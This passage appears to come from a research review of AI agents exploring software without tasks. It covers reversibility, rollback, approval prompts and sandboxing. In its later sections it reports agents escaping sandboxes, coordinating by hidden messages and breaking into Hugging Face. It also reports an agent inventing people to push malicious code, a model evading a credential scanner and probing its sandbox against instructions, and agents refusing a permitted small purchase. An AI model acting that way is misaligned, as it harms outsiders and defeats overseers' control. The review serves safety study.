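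The agents could also overwrite the records, but the study doesn't report how often they did. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a file that contradicted the records in 13.3% of its open-ended runs and wrote only accurate, checkable content in 37.2%. So it got something wrong in about a quarter of the runs where it wrote something that could be checked. An agent that leaves a false budget figure in a shared folder causes a small harm without deleting anything or breaking a rule.

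### Noticing without acting

One explanation for all this reading is that models don't follow up on what they notice. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) tested this on agents that had tasks, by placing the complete solution in their environments. In one example, an agent listed an app called "solution" among those available and moved on without opening it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents succeeded 55.9% of the time with a solution file present, and 81.7% when the prompt told them to run it. They could use the solution but often didn't investigate it unprompted.

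If an agent never presses an unlabelled button, it may have judged the button risky, or it may not have investigated it. In the second case, the agent only appears cautious, and a prompt that encourages curiosity could lead it to press the button.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, tools to list, read and write files and to run code. They prompted it to propose its own task when the user gave none, solve it and save a summary for its next run. The files it wrote stayed in place, so its projects had lasting effects.

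The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them unimaginatively. Its projects included a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for checking square numbers. Sometimes it forgot to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one again. It explored its surroundings only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. The researchers give examples instead of counts, and they didn't measure harm. The agent worked in the folder that held its own program, so a careless project could in principle have overwritten the agent's own code.

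The blog post *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes a similar experiment. Ou gave an agent a clean computer and no goal, then restarted it 42 times, leaving its earlier work in place each time. Anthropic's Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complex patterns, while OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. The themes stayed the same when Ou repeated the whole experiment from scratch several times (the exact number isn't reported). By the end, both programs were too disordered to maintain.

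An earlier version of Ou's system did more obvious damage. It paired an agent that set goals with one that wrote code, and nobody tested the results. After about 500 rounds, the program had grown to between 60,000 and 70,000 lines. The goal-setting agent decided that this was too large and ordered a major rewrite, after which the program stopped working. Later rounds gradually repaired it, though hidden faults remained. The agents had broken only their own program, but if they had chosen to do the same to a company's live system, they would have caused an outage.

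### Real accounts and real money

Some agents have had access to the outside world as well. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest that gives each agent its own virtual computer, along with memory files, email and a group chat. The organisers usually set a shared goal, but in some weeks they let the agents choose. According to AI Digest's summary of one such week, *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, one agent practised the puzzle game 2048 and another finished an eight-article newsletter. The agents also spent much of the week documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. A language model wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

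AI Digest reports that during another free week, in February 2026, agents found that GitHub had hidden several of their accounts from other users and that code they thought they had uploaded had never arrived. Neither problem is serious in itself, but these agents were often wrong about what their actions had done, and an exploring agent's notes are the main thing it passes on to later work.

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a prepaid card holding $5 and asked them to spend it on anything they liked. They wrote the paper for a humorous venue, but the payments were real. Seven agents refused, some because they suspected fraud, and one stalled. The other three chose to donate to charity, although one of them got the researchers to complete the payment and another asked before clicking the final button.

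ChatGPT's browser agent accounted for three of the eleven trials and behaved differently in each. When it could access its memory of a user who worked in computer security, it donated to a digital-rights group. With memory switched off, it donated to Médecins Sans Frontières. In a private browsing session, it stalled. With one trial of each kind, we can't separate the effect of memory from chance, but the varied results show that a single refusal or donation does little to predict the next attempt.

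*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides the richest evidence. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigning them tasks. The agents had long-term memory, online accounts and payment tools, and they woke on a schedule. Each agent spent from a budget whenever it ran, and its operation would end if the budget ran out. The agents therefore had a reason to keep themselves going that an agent told only to look around doesn't have.

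One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5. Outsiders also noticed the agents posting in bulk, and someone dismissed the results as "slop". The most worrying incident began with an unsolicited email containing an API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service. One agent used the key to run a command before checking who had sent it. This did no serious damage, and the agents later began recording how much they trusted each contact.

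Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempt to get around containment. They add that this does not guarantee safety, because people monitored the agents and could stop any of them. But the agents designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group agreed that its host machine had died. Szeider's agents had not been set up to value survival, and none tried to outlast its session.

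*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a more cautious design and reports one overnight session on a user's computer. The agent began work after the user had been away for 30 minutes and chose its own tasks from built-in routines. Its policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible local maintenance, and prohibited publishing, payments and destructive changes. These limits are sensible for the accounting software too. But an agent in unfamiliar software still has to learn which actions are reversible before it can follow a rule that allows only those.

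### How far can anyone trust an idle agent?

The results from the public-service files don't rule out rare accidents, though they look reassuring because an idle agent does little damage. Even if none of the 1,800 open-ended runs had caused serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 600, by the same calculation as for Szeider's runs. At that rate, a company that ran such an agent 10,000 times would expect about 17 incidents. This estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as in the test, which is the weaker part of the argument.

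Small changes in wording can alter behaviour a great deal. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their open-ended prompts without changing the meaning. In the nearly empty sandbox, one model's tests of its limits fell from around three per run to almost none. In the education folder, Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. The rewordings affected inactivity less, and Qwen still wrote nothing in most runs. Ou gave an agent one guideline, to spend about 80% of its effort improving what it had and 20% trying new things. Without the guideline, the agent kept adding shallow features, but with it the agent developed a single line of work in depth.

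Masumori and colleagues started with software that told agents they had no independent goals, must not pursue self-preservation or power, and must stay silent when idle. About a month into the experiment, the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life. Unprompted messages then rose steeply. Other parts of the system also changed during the run, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the prompt change, but the researchers think the prompt change plausibly caused much of it.

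The software around a model also affects what the agent does. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) compares what several products do while working and while idle. During idle periods, the task-oriented agents acted only on a schedule or another preset trigger. Their inactivity is therefore partly due to the product's design, and a developer could end it by adding a timer. In *ClawsBench* (2026), where agents had tasks, GPT-5.4 made 59 times as many calls probing the test system under one set of agent software as under another.

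Newer models may also be less idle. When told to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent Claude model in Kozachek and Srivastava's study, worked on at least one planted problem in 87% of its runs and was idle in only 10%. It also wrote a contradicting file in 35% of runs, a mistake most of the other models had no opportunity to make because they did nothing. In a small repeat of the "Do what you want" test, with 15 runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote contradicting files in 40% of runs, compared with 13% for its predecessor. Most of the models in the study are small or date from 2025 or earlier, and are well behind the strongest models now in use. Scientific American reports that agents built on newer models took unsanctioned actions online in a British government test, though those agents had a task.

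Idleness in a test is weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave alone, because it may result from the prompt, a missing tool or a lack of initiative that the next model won't share. It is better evidence that many instruction-trained models don't seek out harmful things to do when nobody has given them a task.

### Do novelty and control pull against each other?

A longer-running debate concerns agents that act on their own initiative and never stop. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that creativity and control are in tension in any system that keeps inventing, mainly because the designer influences the results only indirectly. For example, the designer may want useful and harmless inventions, but the system runs on simpler incentives, such as "produce something new". The agents that emerge may also acquire incentives of their own.

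Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as an example. It rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control. The researchers think such a departure can be good, since much of what people value has little to do with reproduction. But it also means that choosing the incentives doesn't determine the outcome. The historical record is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest devastated other wildlife and left the pest alone. Ecoffet and colleagues say the existing evidence doesn't settle whether the tension can be resolved.

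Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, give the argument a more exact form. The system turns out one product after another, such as programs or plans, while an observer watches. Let $e(t, k)$ be the observer's average error in predicting the product of time $k$ after watching only until time $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later time $k$, there is a still later time $m$ with

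$$e(t, k) < e(t, m).$$

However far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict comes later. The products must also be learnable, meaning that the observer predicts them better after watching for longer, which excludes television static.

If a system meets this definition, a safety test covers only what the tester could foresee at the time of the test. Sheth and colleagues conclude that testing has to continue for as long as the system runs. They cite a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks, and by then any check from the first day was out of date.

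An unpredictable system is dangerous, though, only if its surprises include new *effects* on the world, and that depends on its tools as much as on its creativity. A program that can only write music may surprise its listeners forever without harming them. Sheth and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a failure of alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. An agent with read-only access to accounting software could invent new kinds of report indefinitely, but once it can send email, some of its inventions will reach other people.

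The agents described above invented nothing harmful, but they don't test the argument well because they invented little of any kind and were hardly open-ended in this sense. An observer who had seen Ou's Codex agent build a to-do app could predict what it would do the next time it started fresh, and Nachkov and colleagues' agent kept returning to square numbers.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving two necessarily worsens the third. They offer examples but no proof, and "necessarily" seems too strong. In As and colleagues' experiment with a pole on a cart, a safety limit made exploration faster, because the dangerous region contained nothing useful. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that once an agent has exhausted the safe part of an environment, any further novelty has to come from the unsafe part.

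They consider three replies to their position:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. Masumori and colleagues' agents did warn one another about a fraudulent marketplace. But Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, describes simulated towns of agents in which order broke down in every world but one, and in one of them the agents burned down the police station and died out. Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a freer one.
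- Open-ended methods can make AI safer, for example by inventing attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues agree, but point out that the same inventiveness can produce failures that nobody has tested for.
- Constraints may fail, or may remove the benefits that make open-ended systems worth building. They reply that they want early safety analysis and don't want a general restriction on the research.

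The third reply is the most serious because, if correct, it would make the whole effort futile. Not all supporters of open-ended AI accept it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration and suggests that methods from safe exploration may carry over. Most of those methods need a cost function that detects harm, which is harder to write for a system that produces things nobody has seen before.

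Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a way to measure the conflict. They call the problem *selective discovery*, which means finding desirable things without ever trying a catastrophic one. In their simplest test, a simulated robot has to find as many new ways of moving as it can without ever crashing into a wall. A version for software could count how many functions an agent identifies before it first sends, deletes or pays for something. An agent that rereads the same file for fifty turns might look safe, but it would score badly.

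## How can an agent probe software and websites without damaging them?

On a hotel-booking site, the "Book now" button may open a payment form for a visitor with no saved card, but book the room immediately for a visitor who has saved a card and turned on one-click payment. The page can look identical in both cases because the account settings are stored on the site's server. An agent that sees only the page often learns what a button does by pressing it.

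Engineers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can limit the damage a wrong guess can do. It makes sense to start with safeguards that work no matter what the agent presses, and to rely last on those that require judging each action correctly. Nowaczyk (2025) recommends a similar order in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, where agents start with mock tools, simulators or read-only access. This recommendation is engineering advice, not an experimental result.

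### Read-only accounts

A prompt can tell an agent to change nothing, but the agent can obey only if it recognises which actions make changes. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) relied on such a prompt when they had language-model agents explore live websites, guided by curiosity. The prompt told the agents not to submit forms, post, pay, delete, register or log in. This prompt and three other kinds produced 38,000 recorded runs. A prompt cannot restrain programs that click buttons and fill in forms at random, which produced another 293,000 runs. The researchers measured how useful the recordings were for training but did not measure how the visits affected the websites.

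If an agent uses a read-only account, the server decides which actions to allow. When the agent presses "Delete supplier", the server checks the account's permissions and refuses, so the agent doesn't need to know what the button does. This is a form of least privilege that an engineer can apply before the agent has a task.

An agent limited to read-only access leaves much of the software unexplored. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, catalogued 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. By their draft labels, 333 of the tools (62%) change nothing. Read-only access would block the other 203, including 115 that they label irreversible.

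Reading can also have effects. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data. Fetching a web page sends its address to someone else's server, and the address can contain a customer's bank details. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a rule that applies once an agent has read data in a session. From then on, it treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless someone has approved the destination. They applied the rule to recordings of attackers trying to hijack agents that had been given tasks. It would have paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, while a rule that paused only writing would have paused 18. The 11 extra pauses all depended on counting web-page requests as possible leaks.

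Many public websites offer no read-only account. The nearest substitute is browsing without logging in, which keeps the agent away from saved payment cards, though it can still submit contact forms.

### Test copies with invented data

The agent has to press the write, send and delete buttons to learn what they do. In a test copy of the software, an engineer can replace the real suppliers with invented ones whose email addresses don't reach anyone. The agent can then press every button, and no real payslips or bank details end up in its notes.

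Researchers already let agents explore copies of websites without an ordinary task. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes 1,500 exploration runs in WebArena, a benchmark built from working replicas of websites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. Each agent had instructions to familiarise itself with a site for at least ten steps. A run succeeded if the agent then typed a fixed sentence saying it had finished, so an agent could pass even after deleting every product in the shop.

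*WebChallenger* (2026) describes a program that maps each website by fixed rules, without a language model, before any task arrives. *WebNavigator* (2026) reports mapping WebArena's sites to a depth of three levels but 136 live websites to only one. The shallower limit was due to time, but mapping live sites less deeply would also be sensible for safety, since the pages that take orders tend to be several clicks in.

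A copy can leave out hazards such as a mail server, and it can also go out of date. One made in March may be wrong by June if an update changes what a button does. The bigger limitation is ownership, since a company can copy its own accounting software but not the server behind someone else's booking site.

### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved record of a system's state, and rollback means restoring it. If an agent deletes an invoice in live software, an engineer can restore it from a snapshot. The agent's own context is even easier to restore, because it is only text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states that a program can always truncate the record of what an agent has read and concluded, but can undo only some of the agent's actions in the outside world.

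Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The email to the suppliers fails the last condition, so restoring the accounting database can't recall it.

Rollback can also destroy other people's work. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's change in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved file with both edits removed only the agent's change. When both had changed the same line, the merge procedure left the file as it was for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, someone added a row to a table that the agent had created. Deleting the table returned the database to its original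 state but also deleted the new row.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Full snapshots failed in all 300 attempts to undo one change while keeping a later one. This was inevitable because a full snapshot predates the later change, but it shows why a nightly backup is poor protection when an agent explores during office hours. Saving only the parts that an action affects worked better, provided that someone knew exactly which parts those were, which nobody does when the action is pressing an unlabelled button.

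Restoring an agent's context can also lead it to repeat actions, such as resending an email it no longer has any record of sending. Replaying stored actions to return to an earlier screen, as OSExpert does, also risks repeating outside effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a log of irreversible effects that the system checks after each restore to avoid repeating them.

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a common network fault in which a server carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. Two small Llama models completed their tasks in 83.5% of trials without the fault. When the fault occurred in those same trials, they recovered in only 46.7%. Agents that retried the request duplicated its effect, for example by charging a customer twice, in 53.3% of trials.

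The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. It prevented every duplicate in the three workflows whose servers supported it. Most servers in the test didn't support it, so the overall rate fell only to 45.4%. An exploring agent also risks duplicating an action when it presses a button, sees nothing happen and presses it again.

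When nobody can restore the earlier state, the agent can take a *compensating action*, such as cancelling an order or refunding a payment. This can also fail, for example if the cancellation deadline has passed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

An agent needs different rules for actions that can be undone and actions that can't. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes of action and suggest a rule for each.

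| Class | What belongs in it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Actions that change nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Changes that meet the three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify a person |
| R2, compensable | Changes that a further action can make up for at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Changes that take a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to reverse, including changes to passwords and access | Ask every time |
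| R4, irreversible | Information sent to outsiders, permanent destruction, and anything else that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone |

An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies, and an unclassified action counts as R4. This default suits exploration because it gives the agent a reason to stop when it doesn't know what an action might do. However, an agent in completely unfamiliar software may do almost nothing until someone labels the actions.

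Writing correct labels is difficult. Their classifier passed all 738 checks of whether it followed its own rules, but those checks didn't test whether the rules were right. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool labels with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the catalogue, 67 were higher and six were lower. The catalogue may therefore understate the danger, although Sufi was a co-author and mostly approved an AI's suggestions. Tool developers' own labels are no safer to rely on, since developers had marked ten tools as read-only that the catalogue lists as irreversible.

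The right class can also depend on details that don't appear in any label. For example, in tests with Chromium and Firefox, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box but not in an editor with formatting. Safari restored neither.

Models can try to judge each action as it comes up. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that grades how reversible each tool call is before it runs. *WebGuard* (2025) tested frontier models on web actions that people had labelled safe, low-risk or high-risk. The models chose the right label less than 60% of the time and caught less than 60% of the high-risk actions. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better. None of these tests of labels, scores or undo let an agent explore without a task.

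### Searching without losing the way back

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, built reversibility into the way an agent searches a website. Their system proposes several actions on each page, keeps the untried ones in a queue and returns to earlier pages when a path looks unpromising. It sorts actions into four classes:

- *Safe* actions change only the page in the browser, for example by scrolling or opening a menu. Following a link also counts as safe.
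- *Destructive* actions change something that lasts, such as data on the server or the browser's cookies.
- *Terminating* actions end the search because the agent thinks it has finished.
- *Invalid* actions would produce an error, like a click on a disabled button.

The system rejects invalid actions before running them. Before the agent presses anything, the system treats buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive, unless the label suggests something harmless like "back" or "search", and treats links as safe. After the action, it inspects the browser's network traffic, because POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change something, whereas a GET request normally just fetches data.

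The second check classed only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first as destructive. That figure reflects false alarms but doesn't measure how many destructive actions were missed. A link that unsubscribes a user as soon as it is opened could pass both checks, because it is a link and sends a GET request.

To go back, WebOperator follows these steps:

1. It finds the nearest earlier page that has its own web address and looks the same after a refresh.
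2. It opens that address in a second browser tab.
3. It replays the few remaining actions there, and before each one it compares the page with a stored record of how the page looked the first time.
4. If anything differs, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab as it was. If everything matches, it continues from the restored page.

A failed replay in a second tab can't spoil the original page, but it could still change data on the server because the two tabs normally share a login. After a destructive action, WebOperator discards all earlier pages as out of date and starts a new search from the current one, without trying to undo anything. The method mainly protects the agent's search from the consequences of its actions, and protects the website only by delaying destructive actions.

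With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier search method using the same model. On a smaller set of 155 tasks, adding ordinary search to the agent lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Handling destructive actions separately did not change that rate. A better rule for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7%, and the second tab raised it to 60.0%. Dihan and colleagues measured completed tasks and did not count damage.

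Their agents all had tasks, and they chose actions using a model that scores how much each one helps with the task. An engineer could have the model score actions on finding new pages or functions instead. The agent would then try the safe actions first, which is a good order for exploring, but it would turn to the destructive ones when the safe ones ran out, so it would need a rule to stop at that point.

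### Previewing an action

An agent with a world model can predict the result of a click without clicking. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?*, a survey from August 2026, gives the example of a web agent about to press "Purchase". The agent first predicts the next page, and changes its plan if the prediction shows an unintended charge.

An agent may not use a simulator well, even a good one. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an optional simulator in four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake with holes, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in a puzzle. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. All the agents had goals.

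How often models used the simulator varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick used it at least once in 99.6% of cases, GPT-5 in 20.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 6.6%. When the simulator was available, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The most encouraging result for safety was on the frozen lake, where GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success was lower in all four tasks than without a simulator.

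Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck in loops or kept replanning after a simulation. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess instead of comparing several possibilities. An exploring agent has less reason to use it that way, since it has no favoured plan to confirm, but the researchers didn't test one. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use simulations better.

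Results published since then are mixed. Xiao and colleagues trained their world model on about a million recorded interactions, mostly from live websites. An agent that used it to compare three possible actions at each step improved its score on a set of short web tasks from 64.3 to 67.5 at best. They also found that the model predicts overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. This is a safety problem because an agent is more likely to click when the model predicts that the click will succeed. According to the August survey, confidently wrong predictions can be worse than none.

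Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Editing World Model* that predicting what a tool will return has limited value when the agent can simply run the tool. This is convincing for a web search but not for a payment, because the money has already been sent by the time the agent sees the result. Their system labels each step as critical, exploratory or noisy before it runs, and rewrites the noisy ones. It raised average scores on six benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. But the labels describe progress on a task, so deleting a database would count as critical if the task required it, and the labels have no clear meaning when the agent has no task.

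Even a perfect preview of a website shows only the next page, which may not reveal everything a click does. For example, if clicking a button emails every supplier, the next page may show only the word "Done".

### Asking a person before a lasting change

The last measure is to have the agent stop and ask. In the simplest version, the agent pauses before any action above a chosen class, shows a person what it is about to do, and waits for an answer.

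Frequent approval requests burden the people who have to answer them. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's session rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or for more than one in five of the agents' actions. At that rate, an agent that explored for 500 actions would make over a hundred requests. People who answer that many may stop reading them, and the study didn't test whether people approve the right things. An agent exploring with no task might ask even more often, since it tries functions that an ordinary job wouldn't use.

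An agent that decides when to ask for confirmation must also recognise the cases that require it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well models follow a policy on when to seek confirmation while using a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other cases. If 0.93 means that the model handles 93% of cases correctly, and mistakes are independent, an agent that meets 20 such cases has a 77% chance of getting at least one wrong. A separate test deliberately placed other people's changes where the model might overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5.

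OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. These tests involve agents carrying out requests, so they don't show how either model would behave if told only to look around.

An exploring agent may find it more useful to ask a person what a button does than to ask permission to press it. To give permission, the person has to weigh a risk against a task that doesn't exist yet. Explaining what the button does is easier, at least for someone who knows the software. If the person says that it emails every supplier, the agent has learned what it wanted to know and no longer needs to press it.

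### Mapping a booking site

Suppose an agent has to map an unfamiliar hotel-booking site before being told which trip to book. The site belongs to another company, so the engineer can't copy it, take snapshots of it or get a read-only account. Instead, the engineer opens a new account with no saved card, using an email address no one else depends on. The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to this imaginary site.

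| Action | Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Open a hotel's page or search for rooms | R0 | Goes ahead |
| Change the display currency | R1 | Writes down the old setting, tries the new one, restores the old one and reports the change |
| Hold a room for 15 minutes | R2 | Asks, unless the engineer has approved a fixed number of holds |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | R2 | Asks, and gives the cancellation deadline |
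| Change the account's password | R3 | Asks every time |
| Pay for a non-refundable room | R4 | Leaves it alone and records where it is |
| Send a message to a hotel | R4 | Leaves it alone and records where it is |
| Press an unlabelled icon | R4 until someone identifies it | Asks what it does |

WebOperator's checks would add a rule against invalid actions, such as clicking a greyed-out date. They would also treat the "Search" button as harmless because of its label. But if the site sent searches as POST requests, the second check would classify the search as destructive.

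The temporary hold is hard to classify because releasing the room makes it available again, but a family that saw "sold out" may have already booked elsewhere. The hold belongs in R2 only if the engineer accepts that risk, which would be greater with fifty holds in an afternoon than with one.

The "Continue" button below the form for guests' names might show a summary or send the reservation. Even without a saved card, clicking it could make a booking, since some hotels let guests pay on arrival. A world model would probably predict a summary page because most booking sites show one, but this site may be different. The agent should treat the button as R4, look for an explanation in the site's help pages, and mark the button as unexplored if it finds none. If Tuesday's task turns out to be booking a room, a person can approve the click then.

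## Do sandboxes and monitoring contain an exploring agent?

A sandbox can prevent harm even when the agent misjudges its own actions. If the sandbox has no connection to the mail server, an exploring agent can press every button it finds without emailing a supplier. Monitoring is a backup in case the sandbox has a hole or an engineer has deliberately left a way out. In 2026, several organisations discovered that their agents had escaped or misused a way out, and some published detailed accounts.

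The strongest field evidence on containment comes from these accounts, in which the agents had tasks, mostly cybersecurity exercises. What it shows about the boundary also applies to agents without tasks, because a network filter blocks or allows a connection regardless of why the agent tried it. But agents without a task may try more or less often. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a hole, agents that make ten attempts per run will get out about once in 100 runs, while agents that make one attempt in every ten runs will get out about once in 10,000. The incidents show that capable agents can find holes, but not how often an agent would find one if its only instruction were to look around.

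### Out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on exercises that required them to exploit a flaw in a program to recover a hidden answer. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but their sandboxes could reach a shared internal service. Agents used that service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for solutions. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents got out of the sandbox and hundreds joined the attack.

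Agents first messaged each other on May 12, during training, and first made an unintended internet connection on May 26. An internal team noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the messages. Their staff rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were communicating again. A security alert led investigators to them on July 19, 54 days after the first connection. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

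Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been answered correctly by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages. An agent without a task has no impossible assignment to complete, which is the best reason to expect fewer escapes from it.

Two other findings suggest the opposite. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the main model and found that the model in that run had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools. Training rewarded this behaviour because it helped the model cheat. An agent trained for coverage would earn reward for much the same behaviour without cheating. Some agents also stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access, credentials and information that the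 group might find useful. This resembles reward-free exploration, which aims to prepare an agent for whatever task may come.

The messages usually began when one agent left a note for itself and another agent found it. Exploring agents also write notes, so engineers running several at once should give each one separate storage and check that the others can't read or write to it.

### An open connection to the internet

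A sandbox can fail to protect outsiders even if no agent escapes it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

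| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The runs weren't independent, so these percentages are less informative than they look. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

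In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

Anyone who lets an agent explore live websites has a similar arrangement. The sandbox protects the engineer's computers, but the agent can still harm everyone else through the open connection. The company in the accounting example has even less protection on Monday, because the agent is exploring the software that holds the records the company needs to protect.

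AISI had not told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because earlier experience with models trained to behave as their developers intend (alignment training) hadn't suggested they needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had the information they needed. An exercise of this kind implies at least some limits, which weren't enough to prevent the misbehavior, and an instruction to explore implies even fewer.

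Anthropic has made a similar disclosure. AISI mentions recent incidents that the company reported, and Constellation Research's note on the first training pause, *OpenAI*, links to an article about Anthropic's statement that Claude had hacked three companies.

### Failures that appeared only in use

Testing a model before use doesn't necessarily show how it will behave over a long session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The company's usual tests had not captured the unwanted behaviour that staff later saw during limited, monitored use.

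Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them. This model often kept trying. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a credential, so it disguised the credential to get past. It was open about this, both to the user and in its reasoning.

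OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. Approving actions one at a time can miss a leak prepared in several steps. In the accounting software, for example, an agent might open the supplier list, export it and attach a file to a draft, and each action may look harmless on its own.

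OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. The replays were an imperfect test because a model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

Some of the misses are worrying for task-free exploration. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began looking around other live machines, including some that belonged to other employees, though it failed to get into those. Looking around like this is close to what an exploring agent does all the time. In another, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and only a lucky timeout prevented this.

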